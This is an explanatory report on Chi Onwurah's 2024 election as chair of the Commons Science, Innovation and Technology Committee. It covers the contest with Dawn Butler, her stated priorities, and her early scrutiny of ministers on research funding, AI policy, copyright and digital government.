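# Chi Onwurah's 2024 election as chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and her agenda

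## The committee, the candidate and the vote of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the House of Commons elected Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP for Newcastle upon Tyne Central and West, chair of its Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She beat a fellow Labour MP, Dawn Butler, by 377 votes to 183, according to Times Higher Education's *Spurned ex-shadow minister takes science select committee role* (2024). Labour had returned to government two months earlier after fourteen years in opposition. Onwurah had shadowed the Conservatives' science ministers for eleven of those years, and as chair she would question ministers of her own party about the same subjects.

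### What the committee and its chair can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department's spending, administration and policy. Departmental committees usually have eleven members, all backbenchers (MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople). The members choose a subject, gather written submissions, question witnesses and publish a report with recommendations. The government then usually has 60 days to reply (Dods Political Intelligence, *Select Committee Chairs Report 2024*, 2024). Ministers can reject any recommendation, and a committee cannot pass laws or order a department to act.

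The committee also has less power over witnesses than the formal wording suggests. The Commons gives its committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records", but Dominic Cummings, former campaign director of Vote Leave, declined an invitation to give evidence to an inquiry on fake news, according to the Hansard Society, a parliamentary research body. A 2022 PoliticsHome article called it an open secret in the committee corridors that these powers "had no teeth".

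A chair's power is mostly influence. The Institute for Government, in *Election of select committee chairs and members in the House of Commons*, reports that its earlier research found the chair to be the most important factor in a committee's impact. The chair shapes what the committee examines and how. But the other members can outvote the chair, and the governing party usually holds a majority of the seats.

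The committee had two duties. The first, according to UK Parliament's page *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, was to examine the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and its associated public bodies. DSIT, the ministry for AI and digital policy, was formed in February 2023 and took in the government's central digital teams in July 2024. Andy Burnham broke it up when he became prime minister in July 2026, as Civil Service World reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. The second duty was to make sure that policy in every department rested on sound scientific evidence. This allowed the committee to cover a wide range of subjects, and in the year before the election it published on nuclear power, insect decline and viruses that kill bacteria.

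### The AI work that Onwurah inherited

Onwurah's predecessor was Greg Clark, a Conservative and former universities minister. He had chaired the committee since January 2020, apart from a gap in 2022 that began when he joined the cabinet, according to a notice on Wired-Gov. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the committee opened an inquiry into how Britain should govern AI. The inquiry produced two reports.

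The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the first, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August 2023. It listed twelve challenges that any system of rules would have to meet. Several concerned harm to individuals: biased outputs, loss of privacy, faked images or words that misrepresent a person, and who is liable when somebody uses a model to do damage. Others concerned the industry. A few organisations held the large datasets and computing power that the strongest models need, developers disagreed over whether to publish their code, and some models drew on others' copyrighted work. The committee also listed the "black box" problem (some models cannot explain why they produce a given result), disruption to jobs, and the need for international coordination. The twelfth was the existential challenge. Some people think AI is a major threat to human life,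 and the committee wrote that if this was possible, governance had to protect national security.

Clark's committee asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, in which the monarch sets out the government's plans for legislation. It reckoned that if a bill missed the coming session, none could pass until late 2025. The Conservative government included no such bill in its programme of November 2023. A month later the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the committee that every government would have to legislate eventually, but that ministers did not want to rush and get it wrong.

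The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the second report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May 2024, during the general election campaign. By then it had heard 33 witnesses and received more than 100 written submissions. The committee's main recommendation was that the next government should "stand ready" to introduce AI-specific legislation if the existing approach proved insufficient. That approach combined the work of existing regulators, existing law and voluntary commitments by the leading developers. The committee also asked ministers to set out what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's measured performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether those conditions had been met.

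This request was more conditional than the committee's 2023 one. Instead of a bill by a given date, the committee now asked for a test and regular assessments against it. It was sharper on other matters. It had heard reports that developers were not giving the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, access to new models before release. In its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it called on the next government to name any company that refused. It also judged the £10 million set aside to help regulators cope with AI "clearly insufficient". The committee calculated that, if split evenly among the fourteen regulators that the government had asked for AI plans, the money would give each the equivalent of about 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

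The committee addressed all this to whoever won the election. Parliament dissolved two days later, ending every select committee, so a different government replied to a different chair. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a special report containing the government response, came out on 10 January 2025.

Labour's manifesto, quoted at the time by Computer Weekly, had meanwhile pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". On paper, this went further than Clark's committee, which had asked only that the government be ready to legislate. Labour was less definite once in office. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered on 17 July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful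 models. The speech covered more than 35 bills, but Coulter noted in a Reuters report, *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, that it proposed no specific law on AI. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, also checked the background notes and found nothing about what the requirements would be. The best indication it found was a February 2024 remark by Peter Kyle, who had since become science secretary, that Labour would legally require AI companies to share their testing data.

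### Onwurah's career before the contest

Onwurah came to politics from telecommunications. She told fellow MPs in a campaign letter that she had worked for two decades as a chartered engineer, building networks including Nigeria's first for mobile phones. Her nomination statement said that she spent 17 of those years in the private sector before becoming Head of Technology at Ofcom, the communications regulator (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024). When she entered Parliament in 2010 she was, by her own account, its only chartered engineer.

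Labour gave her the innovation and science brief almost at once. She held it until 2013, took a wider version that included industrial strategy from 2016 to 2020 under Jeremy Corbyn, and then held the science, research and digital brief under Keir Starmer. She lost part of this last brief when Labour reshuffled its team to match the Conservatives' creation of DSIT. Computer Weekly's *Labour reshuffle expands shadow ministerial team on digital, technology and innovation policy* reported that subjects she had covered went to three spokespeople. Onwurah moved to the business team. The same article called her the party's main expert on technology since 2010.

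She had also sat on the committee for about ten weeks, from 2 March to 11 May 2020, according to UK Parliament's *Chi Onwurah* record. Starmer appointed her to his front bench that April, and by convention frontbenchers do not serve on select committees. In her letter, she says that during those weeks, at the start of the first Covid lockdown, she worked with the Commons authorities to bring in Zoom so that backbenchers could go on questioning ministers.

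After the July 2024 election, Starmer passed her over for the science post in DSIT and gave it to Lord Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, whom many people knew from the pandemic. Times Higher Education attributed the choice to Starmer's wish to bring experience into a new government.

### From allocation to ballot

Before a chair election, the Speaker's office works out how many chairs each party is due from its strength in the House, and the party whips, who manage each party's MPs, negotiate which party gets which committee. The Commons approved the allocation on 30 July 2024. UK Parliament's *Election of select committee Chairs* (2024) lists 18 chairs for Labour, five for the Conservatives and three for the Liberal Democrats. The science, innovation and technology chair passed from the Conservatives to Labour, so only Labour MPs could stand for it, though MPs of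 every party could vote.

In her letter, Onwurah asked for support "if allocated to Labour", so she was canvassing before anyone knew whether the post would be open to her. She had plenty of time to continue, because the vote, which usually takes place 14 days after the allocation, had to wait until the summer recess ended.

To stand, a Labour candidate needed the signatures of 15 Labour MPs. Candidates from small parties need only a tenth of their party's MPs. Candidates could add up to five signatures from other parties, had to declare relevant interests, and could attach a statement. An MP could sign for only one candidate per committee. Two candidates had been nominated when nominations closed at 4 pm on Monday 9 September.

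Voting took place on the Wednesday between 10 am and 4 pm, according to the announcement in the chamber reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The ballot was secret, a rule that dates from 2010. Before then, according to a Hansard Society guide, committees normally chose their chairs from among their own members, and because the government usually had a majority on each committee, its whips had a large say in who got the job. A secret vote of the whole House makes it much harder for whips to reward or punish anybody for how they voted.

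MPs elect committee chairs by the alternative vote, ranking the candidates in order of preference. Under Standing Order 122B, a candidate who receives more than half of the first preferences wins. If nobody does, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and those ballots pass to the candidate ranked next, until somebody has a majority. Onwurah's contest had only two candidates, so unless they tied, one of them was certain to win on first preferences. She needed 281 of the 560 votes and won 377, or 67 per cent.

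The Speaker announced the winners that evening. Hansard (2024), the official record of debates, records that 577 MPs took part in the day's ballots. Seventeen of them therefore cast no valid vote in the science contest.

### Two technologists

Both candidates had worked in technology before politics, which is unusual among MPs. Butler began as a computer programmer. She had first entered the Commons in 2005, five years before Onwurah, and unlike Onwurah had been a government minister. She had also served on the committee since 2020, including for both of its AI reports, so she was the candidate who had worked on the twelve challenges as a member.

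Onwurah based her case on her long experience in the subject. She cited her engineering work and her eleven years of shadowing ministers, and said that only one sitting MP had raised science and engineering in Parliament more often than she had since 2010. She declared four professional interests, including her status as a chartered engineer and an honorary fellowship of the British Science Association, while Butler declared none. Both candidates' statements included AI and disinformation among the subjects they wanted the committee to look into.

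Onwurah and Butler each had the maximum of 15 Labour backers and five from other parties. Parliament publishes no more names than that, so the lists cannot show who had wider support. Three of Onwurah's Labour backers won committee chairs on the same day (Bill Esterson, Debbie Abrahams and Ruth Cadbury), as did three of Butler's (Andy Slaughter, Sarah Champion and Florence Eshalomi). Wes Streeting, the health secretary, also backed Onwurah. Her backers from other parties were four Conservatives and a Liberal Democrat; Butler's were three Conservatives, a Liberal Democrat and Liz Saville Roberts of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

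Unlike Onwurah, Butler had the backing of members of the old committee. Clark called her "an excellent colleague" and praised her commitment to holding the powerful to account. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party, another former member, vouched for her technical skill. They were the people best placed to judge, but both had left the Commons by September and could not vote. Of the 650 MPs who could, 335 were new, and probably few of those had watched the old committee at work.

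The ballot was secret, so there is no record of why MPs voted as they did, but the results across all the committees offer a hint. In *Select committee chair elections*, an analysis for the Hansard Society, Geddes and Holden Bates (2024) found that just over a third of the 52 candidates for 27 chairs had frontbench experience in the relevant field, compared with 52 per cent of the winners. They suggest that such experience helped. Onwurah had more of it than almost anyone, but the numbers are small and the link is only a correlation.

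Onwurah's contest with Butler was typical of that year in having two candidates. Fourteen contests had two, four had three, and one, for Transport, had four. Eight chairs were elected unopposed, the lowest share since these elections began. The science contest was unusual because both candidates were from ethnic minorities. Geddes and Holden Bates counted six such candidates across all the committees, and all but Butler won.

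MPs complained of campaign leaflets under their doors and a flood of WhatsApp messages, and Cat Smith won the chair of the Procedure Committee on a promise to stop them. In *Elections within the House of Commons* (2026), that committee proposed banning paper campaign material and allowing no more than 14 days between nomination and vote.

Geddes and Holden Bates also wrote that there is some evidence that MPs use committee chair posts to launch or relaunch ministerial careers, and that Starmer as opposition leader had a record of promoting chairs. They gave Onwurah as an example to watch, along with Emily Thornberry, the new chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, who had also served for years as a shadow minister and received no government job. In the previous parliament, Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, had become chancellor after chairing the health committee. A chair who accepts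 a ministerial job has to resign from the committee post. This incentive is awkward for a chair from the governing party, because the prime minister appoints ministers and also leads the government that the committee is there to criticise.

On the night Onwurah was elected chair, the committee had no other members. The parties could elect their members only after the autumn conference season, and a new chair formally takes up the post when the House has appointed the rest of the committee. Until then, her agenda was what she had set out in her nomination statement.

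## The three priorities she stood on

Onwurah used two short texts to tell MPs what she wanted the committee to do. The first was a "Dear Colleague" letter she wrote in July 2024, probably about a fortnight after the general election, since she congratulated readers whether they had been in Parliament "two weeks or two decades". The second was her nomination statement, which the Commons published in September.

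### The letter to colleagues

Most of Onwurah's letter is about her experience. The policy is in one paragraph near the end, where she wrote that Britain's researchers, innovators and public servants needed support to produce "science-led growth, better health, improved public services and cleaner energy". She said the Commons had to ensure the government delivered on opportunities "from next-gen nuclear to engineering biology", and that as chair she would "focus relentlessly on accountability and delivery".

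Next-generation nuclear means new reactor designs, including some small enough to build largely in factories. The UK government defines engineering biology as designing, scaling up and selling products derived from biology, for example by altering microbes to make a useful chemical. Both fields already had plenty of plans. The previous government had published a national vision for engineering biology, and Clark's committee had called in July 2023 for a strategic plan to deliver nuclear power. A promise to concentrate on delivery therefore made sense, because a committee could ask ministers what they had funded or built since announcing their plans.

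Onwurah did not mention AI in the letter, although she wrote it at about the time of the King's Speech.

By September she had dropped nuclear power from her list, broadened engineering biology into a point about biological research, and added diversity, reproducibility and disinformation. Candidates could write no more than 500 words, according to LabourList's *Select committee elections* (2024), and Onwurah used only about 125 of hers on the three priorities, so what she meant by them has to be inferred partly from her record and the committee's earlier reports.

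### Science, innovation and growth

In her two sentences on the first priority, she wrote that during the election all the major parties had recognised the importance of science, innovation and growth and the link between them, and that this would be a priority for the committee. She did not name an inquiry or a question. Times Higher Education reported that she wanted to build links between the three, which is more definite than what she wrote.

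She was right about the parties. Smith (2024), then president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, complained that science "often barely gets a look-in" at elections but was pleased to find it in the manifestos. The parties agreed less about money, as Chemistry World's comparison of their plans for research and development (R&D) showed. The Conservatives promised to raise public spending to £22 billion a year, a target they had first set for 2024–25 and then delayed by two years. The Liberal Democrats wanted R&D to reach 3 per cent of GDP by 2030 and 3.5 per cent by 2034. Labour set no spending target but offered ten-year budgets for key research institutions, which it declined to name.

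Onwurah, then still shadow science minister, said that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, would be one of the bodies given a ten-year budget. She accepted that no government can bind a future parliament, but pointed to the Aerospace Technology Institute, which had a long-term budget and had attracted a good deal of private money. Kieron Flanagan, a science policy expert at the University of Manchester, told Chemistry World that a real ten-year budget was "just not possible in our system". He expected a ten-year spending plan instead, which he thought worth having, though governments had not always honoured earlier ones.

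The economic argument for the priority is that public research money attracts private money, and the two together produce new firms and products. UKRI estimated in 2020 that each £1 of public R&D spending brings in £1.40 of private spending and that the total yields £7 of net benefit. UKRI distributes much of the public money, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Britain is also not guaranteed to get the benefit. A House of Lords committee warned in January 2025 that the country risked "once again" seeing technology developed at home "exploited overseas" (Cozier, 2025, *The UK is losing its lead in engineering biology*).

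A select committee can ask whether ministers have kept the ten-year promise, and for which institutions, though it cannot set the research budget. It can also ask which parts of the country get the money and whether companies in Britain are making commercial use of the research. Neil Lee, an economic geographer at the London School of Economics, expected Labour to consider whether some of the money Oxford and Cambridge received would do more good in Manchester or Leeds. Onwurah would be checking a pledge she had defended during the campaign. She knew it in detail, but she also had a stake in its success.

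### Neglected and underperforming areas

Her second priority was "neglected or underperforming areas of scientific policy". She gave diversity in STEM and research reproducibility as examples, and added subjects that cross departments and so "fall through the cracks". The previous committee had reported on both examples in 2023, so the new one could press a Labour government on those reports' recommendations.

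The lack of diversity in STEM was a long-standing and well-documented problem. The Science and Technology Committee's *Diversity and inclusion in STEM* (2023) described shortages of women, disabled people, people from poorer backgrounds and some ethnic minorities in parts of STEM education and work. Pupils of Chinese background were often well represented, while Black Caribbean pupils were clearly under-represented at both GCSE and A-level. Girls made up 39 per cent of A-level entrants in maths, 23 per cent in physics and 13 per cent in computing, according to the press notice reproduced in Diversity UK's *STEM ambitions must be matched by commitment to ED&I, say MPs*. Women held 11 per cent of maths professorships. The committee heard that Britain had no black male postdoctoral researchers in physics.

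Some witnesses blamed social expectations for how few girls chose physics and computing, while others thought it was the girls' own preference. The committee said more about schools. Many pupils decide whether to continue with science based on whether they can take biology, chemistry and physics as separate GCSEs, which schools in disadvantaged areas are less likely to offer. The committee wanted every child to have qualified or experienced STEM teachers by 2030, and UKRI to set and meet targets for under-represented groups in its funding awards. It also said that many conclusions of a 2014 report on women in science still applied, which gives some support to Onwurah's word "underperforming".

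The Conservative government replied that it was preparing a cross-government action plan. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *A plan to have a plan* (2023), Clark answered that, without timings or commitments, this amounted to a plan to have a plan. Ministers also had "no plans" for a target to keep pupils studying science to 18, although they had such a target for maths.

Onwurah had already chaired the all-party parliamentary group on diversity and inclusion in STEM, an informal body of MPs and peers with none of a select committee's powers. The group published an inquiry into the STEM workforce in July 2021 (Hilditch, *How can we make the STEM workforce more equitable?*). According to The Engineer, it asked for a statutory strategy on workforce data, and Onwurah said the pandemic had made existing disadvantages worse. When Clark's committee opened its own inquiry, it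 cited the group's finding that white men made up 65 per cent of the STEM workforce (UK Parliament, *Diversity and inclusion in STEM*). As chair of the select committee, Onwurah would be able to put the same questions to ministers and get a formal reply.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Reproducibility and Research Integrity* (2023) strictly defines research as reproducible if somebody else can get the same result using the original materials and procedures, and as replicable if the same procedures give the same result with new data. But the committee used "reproducibility" loosely to cover both, along with how open researchers are about their data and methods.

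When a result does not hold up, later studies may build on it and doctors may act on it. A group led by Stephen Bradley, a GP and researcher at the University of Leeds, told the committee that about 85 per cent of spending on medical research is wasted because of such problems. They called the figure approximate, but argued that the loss was enormous even if the figure was far too high, because the government alone spent more than £2 billion a year on medical research. The committee found no rigorous assessment of the scale of the problem in Britain or of which disciplines suffered most, and it decided against calling it a "crisis". That question was still in dispute when *Is There a Reproducibility Crisis?* (Pethick, Wass and Michaelis, 2025) examined the committee's report and argued for evidence-based approaches.

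The committee thought that fraud explained little of it. Academics need publications in well-regarded journals to get jobs and grants, and journals prefer new and striking results, so researchers gain little from repeating someone else's experiment or publishing one that found nothing. Those on short contracts also lack the time to document their work properly. One remedy is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before anyone collects the data and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. About 300 of the world's estimated 30,000 journals offered this. The committee wanted funders to join in, so that a researcher would get the grant and the promise of publication together.

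It also wanted UKRI to make reproducibility a condition of its grants and to pay for some repeat studies, as the Dutch research council does. It said publishers should correct or retract faulty papers within two months. It was disappointed that the new UK Committee on Research Integrity, a national body that MPs had first proposed in 2018, had left reproducibility out of its strategy. That omission is probably the best evidence that the subject was neglected. The MPs also asked that body to investigate how researchers' growing use of AI affected reproducibility, so this part of Onwurah's agenda included AI, though she did not draw attention to it.

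Her cross-departmental example was "R&D priorities for Biological Sciences". She did not explain it, but her July letter suggests she had engineering biology in mind. Ian Shott runs an engineering biology company and worked on the national vision. He said several departments, including those for science, environment and business, needed to share authority over guidelines in the field, according to The Chemical Engineer's *UK government lays out national vision for engineering biology industry*. The Lords committee later asked for a national champion to coordinate the work.

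The old committee had met the problem when it reported on phages, the viruses that kill bacteria. Doctors in Britain had used phages only as a last resort because they had not completed full clinical trials, and the committee wanted ministers to end what it called a "licensing impasse". The health secretary sent the UK government's reply, *Government's response to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report* (2024). A committee confined to DSIT would have had trouble pursuing this, but Onwurah's would inherit what Clark had called a "dual mandate" when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first met under that name. The committee could also bring several departments into one inquiry, as it did one morning in June 2022, when it questioned ministers responsible for schools, equalities and science for its diversity inquiry.

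### Matters of public interest

For her third priority, Onwurah proposed to scrutinise the parts of science and technology policy that were "key to the public interest", which she would choose with committee members and other MPs. She did not define the public interest or say how she would consult. Sharing the choice had a precedent in the phage inquiry, which had won a competition in which outside institutions pitched ideas to Clark's committee. The promise also gave MPs of every party a reason to vote for her.

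Her only example, which she offered tentatively, was the link between social media algorithms and disinformation. These algorithms choose which posts each user sees. If they favour posts that provoke a reaction, they can spread a false and inflammatory story to a very large audience, even if its author has few followers. Outsiders find this hard to study because the companies keep the details of their systems private. A committee can question the companies in public and ask ministers and regulators what they know. Onwurah's committee opened an inquiry on the subject in November 2024, and she connected it with that summer's riots, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records.

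She ended the statement by calling scientific and engineering skills a "common resource" that everyone should share in. She returned to this idea in an article for PoliticsHome.

### AI in the two candidates' statements

Onwurah mentioned AI once, in her opening sentence. She wrote that it was a time of huge change, "from AI to breakthrough treatments", which created "massive opportunities" for constituents. She did not list AI among her priorities or examples, and she did not mention the promised AI bill or the testing of new models. She made a general promise to build on the committee's past work, but did not mention its two AI reports.

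Butler gave AI much more space. She mentioned it three times in her own words, and Clark's endorsement mentioned it once more. The first issue she hoped to examine was "AI, data harvesting, mis and disinformation", and she wrote that the "industry cannot regulate itself". She said the committee would give the government evidence "to improve legislation". She also raised bias in AI systems and in the data used to train them.

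Her other issues were quite different. She wanted to save the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory, a government testing facility that she thought could be used for phage research. The government had put more than £1 billion into it, and Butler asked why it had "ended up on Rightmove", a property website. She also wanted to examine how politics and Parliament affect scientific progress.

From these two pages alone, Butler seemed more likely than Onwurah to make AI regulation the committee's main business, but Onwurah did not trust the industry to regulate itself. In December 2016 she had called for algorithms to be regulated, saying that they "aren't above the law", according to ITPro's *Should algorithms be regulated?*. Later, as shadow industrial strategy minister, she said that AI could help people whom banks had left out, but not "without appropriate transparency and regulation", according to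 PoliticsHome's *AI advances could help empower the financially excluded*. In her own article from those years, she accused the government of swapping an infatuation with "the money-makers" for one with "the code-makers", and compared the danger to the failure to challenge finance before the banking crisis.

Butler and Onwurah also both named disinformation in what they wrote in 2024. Butler put it under the same heading as AI, while Onwurah wrote of algorithms, and the systems that rank social media posts are a form of AI. The remaining differences probably come partly from the experience each candidate could point to. Butler could present the committee's AI reports as her own work, whereas Onwurah was offering breadth of experience, and her list is similarly broad. Onwurah may also have thought that AI was hardly neglected after two reports in nine months, though she did not say so.

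Neither candidate wrote about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, or about the existential challenge on the Clark committee's list. Butler's examples, much like Onwurah's, were of harm to individuals and to public debate. Butler is listed as a supporter of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which seeks a bill to regulate frontier systems, but the list is undated and is poor evidence of what she would have done as chair in September 2024.

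## How she described the committee's job, and what she first asked about AI

Soon after her election, Onwurah explained what she thought the committee was for in an article for The House, a magazine about Parliament. The article probably came out in the second half of October 2024. The online version, PoliticsHome's *Science should be for everyone*, is undated, but Onwurah (2024) announced it in a post with the same title, which appears on her website directly above posts linking to Commons exchanges of about 15 and 16 October.

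She began by contrasting ministers' enthusiasm for science with what she heard in her constituency. Labour had told voters that science and technology would help with growth, climate change and the NHS. Her constituents, she wrote, were "at best irritated by technology, at worst afraid of it". She said they respected scientists, but distrust was growing, and many had long believed that science was something men in white coats did elsewhere for the benefit of billionaires. She cited unnamed research from 2022 in which only 8 per cent of 14- to 18-year-olds could think of a scientist who looked like them. Only 12 per cent of young people thought scientists represented their views and values.

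Onwurah put some of the blame on MPs. She wrote that, like most people without a technical background, they avoid talking about science because they do not want to get it wrong and look stupid. But MPs are good at talking, she argued, and if they would not embrace science, they could hardly expect their constituents to. She thought the MPs first elected in 2024 might help, since some had run biotech or cyber security companies.

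Onwurah wrote that the committee's job was "literally to talk science to power", by which she meant holding ministers to account for delivering their policies and making sure those policies were in the public interest. She also said it had a duty to check that every department used scientific evidence properly. The committee did this on 28 January 2025, when it questioned senior scientists from the health, defence and science departments, according to its *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025).

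Onwurah wanted the committee to make the public like science more. This was a large part of her agenda, though the Commons had not asked the committee to do it. It can conflict with the committee's job of scrutinising government, because showing that a government technology is unsafe or badly run gives people another reason to be wary of it.

The closest she came to answering this was in a speech on 2 September, nine days before the vote, during a debate on technology in public services. She called herself a "tech evangelist" but said people had good reasons to distrust technology, citing the workers imprisoned because of faulty Post Office software and the students treated unfairly by an exam algorithm. She said many of her constituents felt watched and experienced technology as "something that is done to them". She wanted the people who would use a system to help design it, and researchers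 to evaluate AI in hospitals and schools so that the government could expand what worked and avoid expensive failures.

She said far more about AI in this speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), than in her nomination statement. She praised the AI Safety Institute's testing of models before their release, arguing that the public would accept AI in public services only if they had confidence in it. This argument treats safety as a condition of adoption, and it differs from the argument that the most capable models could themselves threaten human life.

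### The digital bodies and three questions

In the article Onwurah also described a change in what her committee could examine. On 8 July 2024, four days after the general election, DSIT announced that it would take in three bodies from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government. They were the Government Digital Service, which runs the gov.uk website; the Central Digital and Data Office, which led digital policy across departments; and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for public services. Starmer's statement of 24 July, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), made the transfer effective immediately, and DSIT was to be "the digital centre of government". In January 2025 the three bodies merged with the Geospatial Commission under the Government Digital Service's name, according to the government's *Central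 Digital and Data Office* page.

Onwurah wrote that the transfer brought "data, digital and AI policy under the committee's remit". This slightly overstates the change, because DSIT had been responsible for AI policy since 2023 and Clark's committee had already published two reports on it. The transfer added the government's own technology to the remit. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told the committee in December that DSIT had previously been "broadly a funding body" that never had to think about citizens. It now ran services that millions of people used, so Onwurah's committee could ask whether those services worked and what they cost.

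She said that the committee could now ask "some of the key questions of our age", and gave three:

- What ethical framework should govern the digital world?
- How can, and should, Britain best embrace the possibilities of AI?
- How well equipped is the state for digital government?

Her first question could cover limits on AI, but she did not name any. In the second, she assumed that Britain would embrace AI and asked only how.

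In Science in Parliament (2024), the journal of a parliamentary science group, the committee's deputy chair wondered how far DSIT's conversion into "the digital department" would mean a cut in science spending. George Freeman, a Conservative former science minister who had joined the committee on 21 October, raised a similar worry with Kyle at a hearing on 3 December. He asked whether DSIT would still be responsible for turning research into industrial growth, or whether the business department now was. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, replied that the department's responsibilities had not changed and that it had only gained some tools.

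### Her first questions to ministers

Onwurah wrote to Kyle on 2 October, in one of her first acts as chair, about Britain's position on the European Union's next research programme, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Two weeks later she asked him her first Commons question as chair.

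That question, on 16 October, was about regional research funding. The Conservatives had promised to raise research and development spending outside the greater south-east of England by 40 per cent by 2030. Onwurah asked whether Kyle would keep this target, and what else he would do to fund innovation in the regions. Kyle congratulated her and listed some programmes, including a £100 million pilot of "innovation accelerators", but did not mention the target. When she asked again at the December hearing, he said that the government was "committing to those targets", but gave no figures.

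On 20 November Tony Vaughan, a Labour backbencher, asked Kyle about a global network for research on frontier AI safety, and then about working with the United States and China to make the most advanced models safe. Kyle replied that an international network of safety institutes was meeting for the first time that day in San Francisco. Onwurah agreed with Vaughan that such research was needed and welcomed the government's commitment to protecting people from future risks. "But AI affects all of our lives already," she said. Her committee was launching its inquiry into algorithms and online harm that day, and she asked how the government was gathering evidence on the harm AI was doing online now.

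Kyle's reply largely missed the point. According to Parallel Parliament, he talked about the algorithmic transparency recording standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. The standard doesn't show how social media companies' algorithms affect their users. He came closer later in the session, when he answered other MPs by mentioning new research on social media and young people's mental health and platforms' legal duty to assess how their algorithms expose users to illegal content.

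Her most precise question, on 18 December, was about a proposed change to copyright law. Ministers were consulting on whether to let AI developers copy protected works to train their models unless the owners had reserved their rights. For the plan to work, owners needed a practical way to opt out and to find out what a developer had used, but the technology for this did not yet exist in a usable form. Onwurah, speaking as "a former regulator and chartered engineer", welcomed the idea of making the industry build it. But she found the consultation's wording vague, and said that technology companies too often put profit ahead of protecting people and property. She asked the minister, Chris Bryant, to confirm that "if the technology fails, the exemption fails".

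Bryant said she was "100% right". He said there could be no exemption for commercial use without a proper system for reserving rights, which was still far off. The usual method is a file on a website that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. Many companies avoid it, he said, and it protects only the owner's site, while an artist's pictures may appear on many others. Onwurah had accepted the policy's aim and got Bryant to attach a public condition to it, but he did not say who would decide whether the technology worked.

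On 8 January 2025 she turned to the NHS. Companies had told the committee that the health service was slow to adopt new treatments and tests, and one from Newcastle said that adoption was much quicker in America. She asked what "specific steps" Kyle was taking with the health secretary. He gave few specifics, saying that the health secretary had made spreading innovation a personal mission and that they jointly chaired the Office for Life Sciences.

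Five days later, Kyle presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for using AI to improve growth and public services. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had written it for the government, and Kyle had accepted every recommendation. Onwurah said she hoped he would be "as receptive" to her committee's recommendations. She otherwise defended him, asking whether he agreed that critics who thought the plan irrelevant to growth and the public finances misunderstood both AI and business confidence. He agreed, and cited £14 billion of new investment and up to 13,000 jobs. She did not ask what the plan would cost or how the government would know if it had failed, although in September she had warned the House that AI was "the subject of hype as well as hope".

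### What the statisticians wanted, and the missing AI bill

The Royal Statistical Society (2024), the professional body for statisticians, wrote to the new chair on 7 October to congratulate her, offer the help of its new AI task force and make three proposals for her to look into. The first was public investment in open-source AI, whose code anyone can use and adapt, to help Britain compete with large foreign companies. The second was a unit of statisticians and data scientists inside the AI Safety Institute to develop better ways of testing models. The third was a public register of where the public sector uses AI and complex algorithms, with a risk assessment for each system that directly affects citizens.

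The proposals were close to Onwurah's own views, though a body of statisticians has an obvious interest in the hiring of statisticians. In her September speech she had also called for evaluation, suggested open-source software as a way to avoid depending on one or two suppliers, and cited the same exam algorithm as a warning. Kyle's transparency standard partly overlapped with the register. Even so, Onwurah asked no questions in the Commons about open-source investment or the testing unit between October and mid-January.

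She did not use them to ask about the AI bill either. On 17 October a junior minister, Feryal Clark, had said in a written answer that the government would consult "shortly" on the requirements promised in Labour's manifesto, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At the December hearing another Labour member, Allison Gardner, asked what the bill would contain. Kyle said it would put the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law without making them stricter, and would turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body so that ministers could not interfere with it.

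Onwurah did not ask Kyle when the bill would come. Her own questions, just before this, were about the civil service. She asked how he would get officials to want new technology and pointed out that an advisory board on digital reform had no trade union members, which he conceded "might be a gap". When Gardner then asked who would monitor AI systems after their release, and described how responsibility could get lost between regulators, Onwurah suggested that Kyle write to the committee.

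### A Labour chair and a Labour government

Onwurah opened the December hearing by declaring that she and Kyle had worked together in opposition on some of the policies and ambitions for his department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). She was right to disclose this, since she would be judging ideas she had helped to form.

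Before the Budget of 30 October, university leaders warned of "deep cuts" to research. They feared that the Treasury would hold research funding flat in cash terms while making DSIT pay between £800 million and £1 billion for British membership of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. In an interview with Times Higher Education published on 24 October (*Science committee chair warns against UK research funding cut*, 2024), Onwurah said that cutting research would send a "negative message" to scientists and investors, and that Britain could lose its position as one of the world's leading countries for science. But she defended charging Horizon to DSIT, saying that the Conservatives had already decided on this and that it did not in itself send the wrong message. She said "we will be judged on" the total for science, innovation and technology.

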